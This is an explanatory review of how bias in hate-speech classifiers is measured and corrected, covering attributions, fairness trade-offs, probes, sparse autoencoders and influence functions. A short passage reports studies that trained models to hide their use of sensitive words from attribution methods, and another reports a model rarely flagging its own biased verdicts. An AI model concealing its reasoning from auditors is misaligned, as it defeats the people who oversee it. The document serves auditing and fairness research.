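In a small experiment, six annotators looked at attributions for 48 verdicts and rated how much each verdict seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw occlusion attributions without signs, and at 0.40 when they saw attention. With a norm-based gradient method, the correlation was only 0.12, although the annotators found its displays the easiest to interpret.

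Engineers with access to the model can also measure individual unfairness directly, by swapping the group mentioned in a comment and querying the model again. With two groups, this takes one extra query per comment, whereas occlusion takes one per word and needed about 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Attributions would be more useful where no sensible swap exists, as with a reclaimed slur. But the study evaluated attributions by comparing them with swaps, so its results don't show how well attributions work in those cases.

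### Asking a language model to find the bias

A platform might prefer to ask a language model whether a verdict was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts about comments that mentioned race. They asked both Qwen3-4B and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, whether stereotypes or bias had influenced each verdict. In a second test, they asked the models to name the five words that had most influenced each verdict, and counted the verdict as biased if any was an identity word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the verdicts that relied most on identity words, according to a gradient-based measure.

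| Method | Verdicts flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes/no question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes/no question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its verdicts as biased, and those were much less unfair than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the verdicts it flagged in answer to the yes/no question accounted for only about 17% of the total unfairness. The half selected using gradients accounted for about 98%.

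This comparison may overstate the advantage of using gradients. When a model is very confident, changing any word tends to move its probability very little, and the gradients of that probability are also small. Flagging the model's least confident verdicts might have found many of the same comments. The judges also had to answer a broader question than whether a swap would change the probability. Still, Qwen3-4B's judgments were worse than random selection would have been, so a "no" from it is not evidence that a verdict was fair.

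### Choosing the fairest model

Attributions were much less useful for choosing between models. A platform with several trained classifiers might want to deploy the one that relies least on identity words. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each fine-tuned model and four of each prompted model, most of them with some correction for bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance on identity words in a small validation set and checked the ranking against individual unfairness in a separate test set.

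No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation set. For the prompted models, this measurement ranked the versions perfectly. The researchers suspect that corrections for bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so the same reliance score can mean different things in two models. Scores within a single model remain comparable.

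Neither approach could predict group disparities. Rankings by validation results, including direct measurements of the disparities, did no better than chance at predicting which version would have the smallest differences in error rates on the test set. The validation sets had only 200 to 500 comments, so a platform with more labelled data might do better. But if a platform uses a small sample to pick the classifier with the smallest disparities, its choice may mostly reflect chance.

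### How the corrections work

Once engineers have found a bias, they can change the training data, the training process, the instructions or the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 posts that mention Muslims in a training set break the rules, compared with 10 of the 100 that mention Christians. A classifier can reduce its training error by treating the word "Muslim" as evidence of a violation.

Rebalancing changes how much each kind of post counts. Giving both groups the same number of posts would change nothing here, since each already has 100. The engineer also has to balance the labels within each group, for example by giving each post the weight

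w = N / (G × n)

where N is the number of posts, G is the number of combinations of group and label, and n is the number of posts in that combination. The 60 violating posts about Muslims each get a weight of 200 / (4 × 60), or 0.83, and the 10 violating posts about Christians each get a weight of 5. Every combination then has a total weight of 50, so the group no longer predicts the label. The drawback is that ten posts now have a large influence, including any oddities they happen to contain.

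Counterfactual augmentation copies each post, changes the copy to name the other group, and keeps the original label. The 100 posts about Muslims, 60 of which break the rules, are joined by 100 altered copies of the posts about Christians, 10 of which break the rules. Now 70 of the 200 posts about Muslims break the rules, and so do 70 of the 200 posts about Christians. This only makes sense if the verdict shouldn't depend on which group a post names, and software can't produce a good copy of a post whose meaning depends on a particular group's history.

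Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess the group from the classifier's internal activations. Training improves the adversary's guesses while changing the layers it reads so that guessing becomes harder. Those layers minimise

classification error − λ × adversary's error

and engineers choose λ to set how strongly training hides the group. In practice, software reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the shared layers.

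An attribution penalty uses the explanation itself as a training signal. Training minimises

classification error + α × average reliance on identity words

so the network has to find other evidence for its verdicts. If α is too high, the network may ignore the words altogether. It could then no longer distinguish "Muslims should be banned from schools" from "phones should be banned from schools".

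The engineer can give an LLM moderator a fairness instruction, such as not to rely on stereotypes about religion. This takes little work because it needs no training.

Group thresholds change the score at which the platform acts but not the model itself. In the earlier example of two dialects, raising the threshold for the minority dialect would lower its 4.8% false positive rate, but the platform would miss more violations in that dialect. The platform would also have to identify the dialect of every post, and it would treat some posts with the same score differently.

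### Side effects

None of the established corrections that Wang and colleagues tested improved every measure for every group. These are their results for race in Civil Comments, with disparities and unfairness in percentage points.

| Model and correction | Accuracy | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 78.38% | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
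| BERT, groups balanced | 79.25% | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| BERT, groups and labels balanced | 78.00% | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| BERT, counterfactual augmentation | 76.83% | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 69.55% | 7.13 | 13.25 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, fairness instruction | 70.40% | 4.30 | 11.11 | 2.02 |

Augmentation cut BERT's individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 but raised its false positive disparity from 0.50 to 5.88 and almost doubled its false negative disparity. RoBERTa's false positive disparity also rose, from 2.84 to 6.37, so the increase was probably not due to chance. This is likely because augmentation trains a model to ignore the group's name but doesn't change how it responds to other differences between comments about Black people and comments about white people, which also affect group error rates.

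The fairness instruction improved all the measures in the table, and it lowered individual unfairness for every prompted model and type of group. But on Jigsaw comments about religion, it raised Qwen3-4B's false negative disparity from 5.9 to 26.7 points, even as it raised accuracy from 77% to 89% and cut false positive disparity from 17.4 to 3.1 points. The test set had only 200 such comments, so the exact figures are unreliable, but Llama's false negative disparity rose sharply too. An instruction meant to prevent unfair removals may lead a model to miss more abuse of some religious groups than of others.

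Attribution penalties struck a better balance. They substantially reduced the false negative disparity for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. They also reduced the accuracy gap between gender groups and individual unfairness for race. But reducing one disparity could increase another. When the researchers penalised reliance as measured by Integrated Gradients, BERT's false negative disparity for race fell from 8.9 to between 2.1 and 3.4 points, depending on the variant, but its false positive disparity rose from 1.0 to more than 3, even though they had set the penalty's strength with false positive disparity in mind.

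Combining a penalty with augmentation or rebalancing reduced individual unfairness further, in one case to 0.001 points. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would reach zero, so such a result is meaningful only alongside the classifier's accuracy and group error rates.

An average improvement can also hide new errors at the scores where a platform acts automatically. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 reader comments, with and without the weights described above. Reweighting improved the ranking of harmless comments about all eight groups tested. For example, the probability that a toxic comment with no identity words scored higher than a harmless one about gay or lesbian people rose from 0.80 to 0.92. But in the three groups examined for extreme scores, reweighting also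 raised the share of harmless comments scoring above 0.99 from zero to between 2.5% and 4.3%. A platform that automatically removes posts above 0.99 would have deleted them. The exact rates are uncertain because they are based on very few comments (4.3% was no more than five).

Surana also tried group thresholds on the model without reweighting. The excess error rate fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments about white people, and it rose from 9.3 to 11.2 points for comments about Muslims. Most harmless comments already had low scores, but a few scored so high that no threshold could separate them from real abuse. The groups were also small, and a threshold that works on a few hundred comments may not work on the next few hundred.

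Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers had a similar weakness. When the model decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but its error rate on comments about white people was still 11 percentage points higher than on comments that mentioned no group. The model was confident about many of these mistakes, so a reviewer would not have seen them.

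### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Some of these conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose 5% of the posts that mention Christians break the rules and 10% of those that mention Muslims do, because Muslims attract more abuse. The platform wants its classifier to work equally well for both groups. In each, it should miss 20% of violations and have a precision of 0.8. With 10,000 posts about each group, the rest follows:

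| | Posts about Christians | Posts about Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations caught (80%) | 400 | 800 |
| Total removals, if 80% are correct | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 2.2% |

An acceptable post about Muslims is therefore about twice as likely to be removed. Engineers can't fix this while keeping the precision and the miss rate equal, whatever network they use. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relationship for a group with base rate p:

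false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates, they must also differ in at least one of false positive rate, precision, or the share of violations missed, unless the classifier makes no wrongful removals. To lower the false positive rate for posts about Muslims to 1.1% without missing more violations, the platform would have to raise its precision for those posts to about 89%.

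The result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Chouldechova's equation shows that when these rates differ, a score whose high-risk ratings are equally likely to be correct for both groups must have different error rates.

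The problem isn't limited to yes/no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered scores that are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7 break the rules. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Suppose that violating posts have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that acceptable posts have the same average score, y. With base rates of 5% and 10%,

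0.05x + 0.95y = 0.05

0.10x + 0.90y = 0.10

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is a perfect classifier. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the classifier is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

A platform can still choose how to spread the differences. If it accepts a precision of 75% for posts about Christians and 85% for posts about Muslims, with the same miss rate, the false positive rates are 1.4% and 1.6%. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study by Bell and colleagues, who found that the trade-offs in 18 real datasets were often smaller than the theorems suggest. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes calibrating the scores while equalising the error rates of the final decisions. This avoids the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because the two conditions apply to different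 outputs. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions.

There is no mathematical way to decide which measure to relax. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the choice depends on the consequences. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. By that reasoning, a platform should worry most about unequal false positive rates when it removes posts automatically, and about unequal false negative rates when it selects posts for human review. But the philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness altogether.

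The equation also takes the base rates as given. If annotators wrongly label harmless posts in a dialect as violations, the measured base rate for that dialect will be too high. A platform could then defend a disparity as mathematically necessary when its own labels had created it.

Adding more fairness measures does not solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a classifier can pass any finite list of group comparisons and still fail another one, as long as the groups' data differ in some way. They count any measurable difference between the groups' data as a failure, including harmless differences in vocabulary. The theorem therefore shows that passing a checklist can't prove a classifier fair, but not that every classifier is objectionable.

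A second result in the paper limits what adversarial training can achieve. Suppose training removes all information about the group from the network's features, both overall and among violating and acceptable posts separately. Some feature then occurs in a share v of violating posts and a share a of acceptable ones, and these shares are the same for both groups. With base rates of 5% and 10%, the feature is equally common in both groups overall only if

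0.05v + 0.95a = 0.10v + 0.90a

which simplifies to v = a. The feature is then just as common in acceptable posts as in violating ones, so it can't help the classifier. Matsui Smola and Smola show that removing the information only partly is possible, at a cost in accuracy that grows with the difference in base rates.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

A classifier's explanations can be better for some groups than for others. If moderators use the words an explanation highlights to review doubtful posts, they may find it harder to spot mistakes about a group whose explanations are poor. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured this disparity on HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. The researchers scored, from 0 to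 1, how well attributions ranked the annotators' highlighted words above the others.

With Integrated Gradients, BERT's average was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, a gap of 0.11, though the paper's summary gives 0.08. The average for refugees is less certain because the dataset has relatively few posts about them.

To reduce such gaps, Talukdar and colleagues combined adversarial training with rationale regularisation, which trains a model on the annotators' highlights as well as their verdicts. An extra output predicts, for each word t, the probability qₜ that annotators highlighted it, and training adds the error

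−(1/T) × Σ [rₜ log qₜ + (1 − rₜ) log(1 − qₜ)]

where T is the number of words and rₜ is 1 if annotators highlighted word t and 0 if they did not. A confident wrong guess adds a large error. These are the results for RoBERTa with Integrated Gradients:

| Training | Accuracy | Match with human highlights | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With highlights | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
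| With adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The highlights mainly improved the match, and the adversary mainly reduced the gap. Doubling the adversary's strength reduced the average gap from 0.030 to 0.024 but lowered accuracy to 75.8%.

The study measured the plausibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness. A separate output predicts the highlights, so the verdict need not depend on the highlighted words. Moderators might trust the new explanations more without better reason to. The same concern applies to training attention weights to match human highlights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the correlation between the two rose from −0.08 to 0.65 for English text, which is unsurprising because training rewarded this match.

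### Bias that survives correction

A correction can remove the evidence of a bias without removing the bias. Suppose engineers penalise a classifier for relying on the word "Muslim". It could learn to rely on "mosque" instead. The attribution to "Muslim" and the measured individual unfairness would then both be low, even though the classifier still flagged too many posts about Muslims. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this isn't inevitable. When they penalised reliance on only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", bias also fell on measures that used 222 words for each gender, though slightly less than when they penalised the complete list. Gender may be an easy case, because pronouns are common.

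Researchers saw a similar problem in the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Early corrections removed a direction in these numbers, such as the one that separated male from female words. According to *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026), Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that words with similar biases still clustered together after the correction. The corrected lists passed the test the correction targeted, but other software could still recover the bias from them.

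The choice of test can hide bias in other fields too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that both groups had the same base rate. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications.

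An apparent improvement may also come from something other than the correction. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned on corrected data with models fine-tuned on the original data, and found that much of the reduction in bias on standard tests may have come from the fine-tuning itself. A platform that compares a corrected classifier only with the version before any fine-tuning could easily overestimate the correction's effect. The researchers had also added counterfactual examples only for the disadvantaged group, and the model kept its stereotypes about women.

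Corrections can also move bias from one group to another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods, including prompts and edits to internal features, on ten language models. Reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often changed the others, and in most experiments the model became worse at ordinary language tasks. The paper tested for stereotypes in general language models, so the side effects on content decisions could be smaller or larger.

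Bias may be hard to remove partly because it forms early. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) concludes that models acquire bias while learning to continue text and keep it through fine-tuning. Most platforms that adapt an existing language model have no control over that first stage.

Some biases have persisted across generations of models. In 2021, HateCheck found that fine-tuned BERT classifiers misjudged abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. The gap for women that Wang and Song measured shows the same problem in much newer language models. Even with a definition of hate speech that covers sex, DeepSeek Flash classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against an individual, but classified the same sentence about each of the six other groups as hate speech.

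Wang and colleagues cite several studies from 2020 in which researchers deliberately trained models to give sensitive words low attributions while still using them. To see whether attribution penalties have a similar effect by accident, they looked for biased verdicts in models they had trained with such penalties. Attention became much worse at finding them, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Occlusion and most norm-based methods still worked. An auditor should avoid relying on the attribution method that the developer used in training. But none of these models had been built to deceive an auditor, so occlusion might do worse against a developer who was trying to hide something.

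## Reading the network's internal features and training data

A developer can train a classifier to hide its use of dialect from attribution methods, but the classifier's activations may still encode dialect. Someone with white-box access can look for it there and can also try to trace a decision back to the training posts that led to it.

A toy layer with only two activations shows what the main techniques can detect. Suppose h₁ is 1 if a post contains a slur, h₂ is 1 if the post is in African American English, and the classifier's final total is

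total = 4h₁ + 0 × h₂ − 2

A slur raises the total from −2 to 2 and the score from 0.12 to 0.88. The layer contains information about the author's dialect, but the classifier does not use it.

### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property, such as toxicity or dialect, from a network's activations. The engineer runs labelled posts through the network, records the list of activations h at one layer, and fits a list of weights v and a constant c so that

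p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + c)))

is close to 1 for posts with the property and close to 0 for the others. Here v·h is the weighted sum of the activations. The output is the probe's accuracy on new posts.

In the toy layer, a probe for dialect would be 100% accurate, although dialect has no effect on the score. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

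A probe also depends on its labels. For *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), researchers had a language model respond to toxic comments, averaged its activations over each response, and fitted a probe at each of 34 layers. A separate toxicity classifier supplied the labels, so the probes could inherit that classifier's biases.

Probes can help engineers compare models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), toxicity probes were more accurate on a language model whose early training data included toxic text than on one trained without it. The average difference was small, about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. A platform that builds a classifier on a model trained only on clean text may therefore start with a slightly poorer representation of toxicity.

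A probe may detect something simpler than its name suggests. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence back to features in earlier layers of a small language model. Predictions based on these features had a rank correlation with the probe's actual confidence of more than 0.66 at every layer and 0.86 at the best one. Two word-related features from the first layer dominated the result, and much of the probe's behaviour resembled that of a keyword list, even though it had a deep network to draw on.

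### Concept vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, goes a step further than a probe by measuring whether a concept affects the output. Researchers developed it for images in 2018. The engineer supplies example texts for a concept and finds the direction v in the activations that represents it, either by averaging the examples' activations or by fitting a linear classifier that separates them from random texts. For each of a set of ordinary posts, software then calculates how fast the classifier's total f rises as the activations move in that direction:

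S(x) = ∇f(h)·v

TCAV score = posts with S(x) above 0 ÷ all posts

The engineer repeats the calculation for random "concepts" to see which scores could be due to chance.

In the toy layer, the gradient is (4, 0) and the dialect direction is (0, 1). Their product is 0, so TCAV correctly shows that dialect has no effect. But suppose half of the dialect examples contain a slur and none of the comparison texts do. The average difference between the two sets is then (0.5, 1), its product with the gradient is 2, and the TCAV score is 1. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the classifier penalises the dialect. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of software that grades language learners' speech, warns that this mixing of concepts becomes more likely in large models. Directions for the same concept can also have inconsistent effects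 in different layers, according to *Explaining Explainability* (2024).

Nejadgholi and colleagues avoided some of this mixing by writing very short examples, such as "They are terrible" for negative sentiment. They tested a classifier trained on 1.8 million reader comments. Moving the activations towards very negative sentiment raised the toxicity total for 87% of random tweets, while neutral and positive sentiment had no such effect, which is roughly what a platform would want.

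The pattern did not hold when the sentences named a group. Even very positive sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims pushed the classifier towards labelling text as toxic, while even very negative sentences about disabled people did not. The developers had already trained this classifier to reduce bias against identity groups, and it scored well on the standard measure.

A low TCAV score doesn't prove that a concept is harmless. When the researchers mixed very negative and very positive sentences into one artificial concept, its TCAV score for toxicity was only 0.01. Yet adding those sentences to tweets raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, almost as much as adding negative sentences (0.12). The score was low because the examples had no common direction.

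A later study, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023), tested whether classifiers treat negative descriptions of a group as abuse regardless of context. It compared three classifiers, named after their training data, on HateCheck sentences that either insult a group or object to such an insult. The error rate in the table is averaged over all possible thresholds, and 50% is no better than guessing. The size of the effect is the average of S(x), with negative values counted as zero.

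| Classifier | TCAV score | Size of the effect | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.05 | 41% |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 | 0.04 | 40% |
| TweetEval | 1.00 | 0.15 | 50% |

The ordinary TCAV score could not distinguish Jigsaw from TweetEval, but the size of the effect was largest for TweetEval, the worst classifier. In every further test, with disgust, anger, sadness and fear, Civil Comments had a higher error rate than Jigsaw but a smaller measured effect. An engineer could use the size of the effect to find an extreme case, but not to rank similar classifiers.

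### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV can only test concepts that the engineer thinks of. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition, the packing of many features into fewer units. It produces a long list of candidate features, some of which nobody may have expected, and *Position* (2025) argues that the method's strength is discovering unknown concepts.

The autoencoder is a separate network that turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

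z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and W₂ contains one direction for each feature. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and engineers choose λ to set how strongly.

This penalty also causes errors. Suppose a feature is present with strength s, its direction has length 1, and no other feature overlaps with it. The autoencoder does best by recording the strength z that minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, it records a feature of strength 1 as 0.8 and drops one of strength 0.15. So if an auditor finds no feature for a dialect, the network may still represent that dialect in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

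*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses a different rule and keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each point in the text. Its developers tested whether a few features could serve as a toxicity classifier. For each of 13 languages, they ran 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts through a Qwen model and calculated, for each feature,

Δ = share of toxic texts that activate it − share of clean texts that activate it

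They selected up to ten features with the highest Δ in a layer and flagged any new text that activated at least one of them. In English, the best layer had an F1 above 0.90. Using a tenth of the labelled texts preserved about 99% of the performance. Features found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

Half of the test texts were toxic, so the 0.90 overstates how well the classifier would perform on a platform. If precision and the share of toxic texts caught were both 0.9, the classifier would have flagged 10% of the clean texts. On the platform described earlier, with 10 million posts a day and 1% of them violating, it would correctly flag 90,000 posts and wrongly flag 990,000.

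An engineer can trace each flag to a particular feature and word, which is an advantage over an ordinary classifier. But the selection rule doesn't prevent bias. If a dialect is more common in texts labelled toxic, a feature that detects the dialect will have a high Δ. The features also don't make the classifier more accurate. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), toxicity classifiers built on autoencoder features had F1 scores within about 0.01 of those built on raw activations at each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B.

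The features also come without names. A person or a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Such a label may describe when the feature is active but not what it does, "an activation regime rather than a causal axis," as the subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) puts it. The search method also affects which features researchers find. For *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), researchers looked for toxicity features by feeding a model a string of profane and derogatory words, then discarded irrelevant features by hand. That search could easily miss features that respond to hateful text without swear words.

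The features behind a bias may look unrelated to it. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examined how a language model guessed people's professions from their names. The five features that contributed most detected formal, academic and technical language, not ethnic names, so an auditor who searched only for features labelled "ethnicity" would have missed them. Switching such features off reduced the bias by 6% to 34%.

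### Changing a feature to test its effect

To find out whether a feature contributes to a decision, an engineer can change it while the network is running and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations, and ablation removes whatever the activations contain in a direction u of length 1:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u

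In the toy layer, ablating the dialect direction (0, 1) leaves every score unchanged. This correctly shows that the classifier doesn't use the information the probe found.

Ablation is still only as reliable as the direction it removes. Ablating the mixed direction from the biased examples, which is (0.45, 0.89) after scaling to length 1, changes a post with a slur but no dialect from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4). Its total falls from 2 to 1.2 and its score from 0.88 to 0.77. The engineer would wrongly attribute this drop to dialect.

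*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this risk with sentence pairs in African American and Standard American English. The researchers averaged the difference in activations across the pairs, tested which layers affected the model's preference for one dialect, and steered mainly those layers. They studied dialect preference in language models, not whether moderation systems remove posts, but the same procedure would work on a content classifier.

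The best evidence on removing a demographic direction comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, four open models showed almost no bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, all four became biased, and one invited Black candidates to interview 11 percentage points more often than white candidates. The biases consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

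The researchers then edited the activations. At each layer they calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, divided it by the activations' standard deviations, and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. Instead of removing this direction, they set every résumé to the midpoint b between the groups:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

If the groups' averages along the direction u are 1 and 3, every résumé gets a value of 2. This change usually reduced the bias to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5 points. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only sign of race, even though the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of artificial examples. The direction is therefore less likely to have reflected only a quirk of the original texts.

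Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Simply ablating the direction severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

Other studies disagree about how well bias can be separated from ability. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, found that removing the parts of GPT-2 and Llama 2 responsible for biased outputs also harmed performance on unrelated language tasks. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports that the parts that process demographic attributes are separate enough to remove without appreciable harm. The range in Karvonen and Marks' results suggests that the answer depends on the model.

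The method may not work as well for content decisions. Setting posts about Muslims and Christians to the same midpoint could make the verdicts more equal. But removing every sign that a post mentions a religion could make the system miss hate speech, as too strong an attribution penalty can. The dialect of a post's author is more like a candidate's race, so it would be a sensible place to start.

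### When several internal accounts fit

Even if every intervention works as predicted, the resulting explanation of the network may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

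Eighty-five circuits gave the right answers on their own. Each circuit's units could be read as logical steps in an average of 535.8 different ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For instance, a network could check for "either input, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and both procedures always give the same answer.

Causal tests did not show which of two candidate procedures the network used. The researchers changed an intermediate step in each procedure and made the corresponding change to the network's activations. A procedure passed if its output and the network's output always changed in the same way. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to parts of the network. The number of explanations that fit rose rapidly in wider networks and fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. A large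 language model may therefore have fewer than its size suggests, but nobody can count them.

Some researchers do not see this as a serious problem. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the network. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to reduce a bias, as Karvonen and Marks did without fully explaining the models. It is less satisfactory for an auditor who has to state why a network removed a post, because a second auditor could give a different, equally well-supported reason.

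In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this would happen with a standard method for finding circuits. He applied the method to GPT-2 small, an old language model, on a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. He varied seven choices that analysts must make, such as how to switch off a connection, and used only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works.

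Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour was mainly in the early layers, and the second most common was that it was in the late layers. When Mahale ignored circuit size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. For randomly chosen circuits of equal size, they differed 38% of the time, so the method found something real. But two competent auditors could still contradict each other in more than a quarter of cases. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and a question about one feature's effect on a classifier might have a more stable answer.

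### Tracing a verdict to training posts

Influence functions look for the cause of a verdict in the training data. Their inputs are the trained network, its training posts and the verdict in question. They estimate how the verdict would change if one training post counted slightly more or less, without retraining the network:

influence = ∇L(verdict) · H⁻¹ ∇L(training post)

L is the error that training minimises, and ∇L shows how L changes with each of the network's weights. For the post in question, L measures the error relative to the verdict the network gave, even if that verdict was wrong. H is the Hessian, a table of how each entry in ∇L changes with each weight. A positive influence means the training post made the verdict more likely.

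Suppose a network has only one weight, the gradients are −0.5 for the verdict and −0.4 for the training post, and H is 2. The influence is (−0.5 × −0.4) / 2 = 0.1. If there are 10,000 training posts, deleting this one would raise the verdict's error by about 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.00001. A single post rarely matters much, so engineers usually look for groups of influential posts with the same fault.

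Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, used this approach to find mislabelled posts. They trained a network to imitate Perspective API, which had given low toxicity scores to many offensive posts without obvious swear words. The 10,000 training posts labelled harmless included 2,000 of these veiled offences. The researchers took 100 other veiled offences that the network would misjudge and ranked the training posts by their influence on those mistakes. They then corrected the labels of the veiled offences among the top 2,000 and retrained the network.

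| Ranking method | Veiled offences in the top 2,000 | Veiled offences caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 400 | not tested |
| Similar activations | 570 | 16.9% |
| Highest training error | 775 | 26.7% |
| Influence functions | 806 | 28.0% |
| Gradient product | 961 | 37.5% |

Before the correction, the network caught only 1.2% of veiled offences in the test set. With all labels correct, it would have caught 76.0%. Influence functions were twice as good as random choice, but barely better than listing the posts that were hardest for the network to fit, a method that requires no example mistakes. The gradient product, which leaves out H and adds up results from several stages of training, did best. When the labels of all 2,000 top-ranked posts were reversed without checking, the network caught 51.1% of veiled offences but wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless posts.

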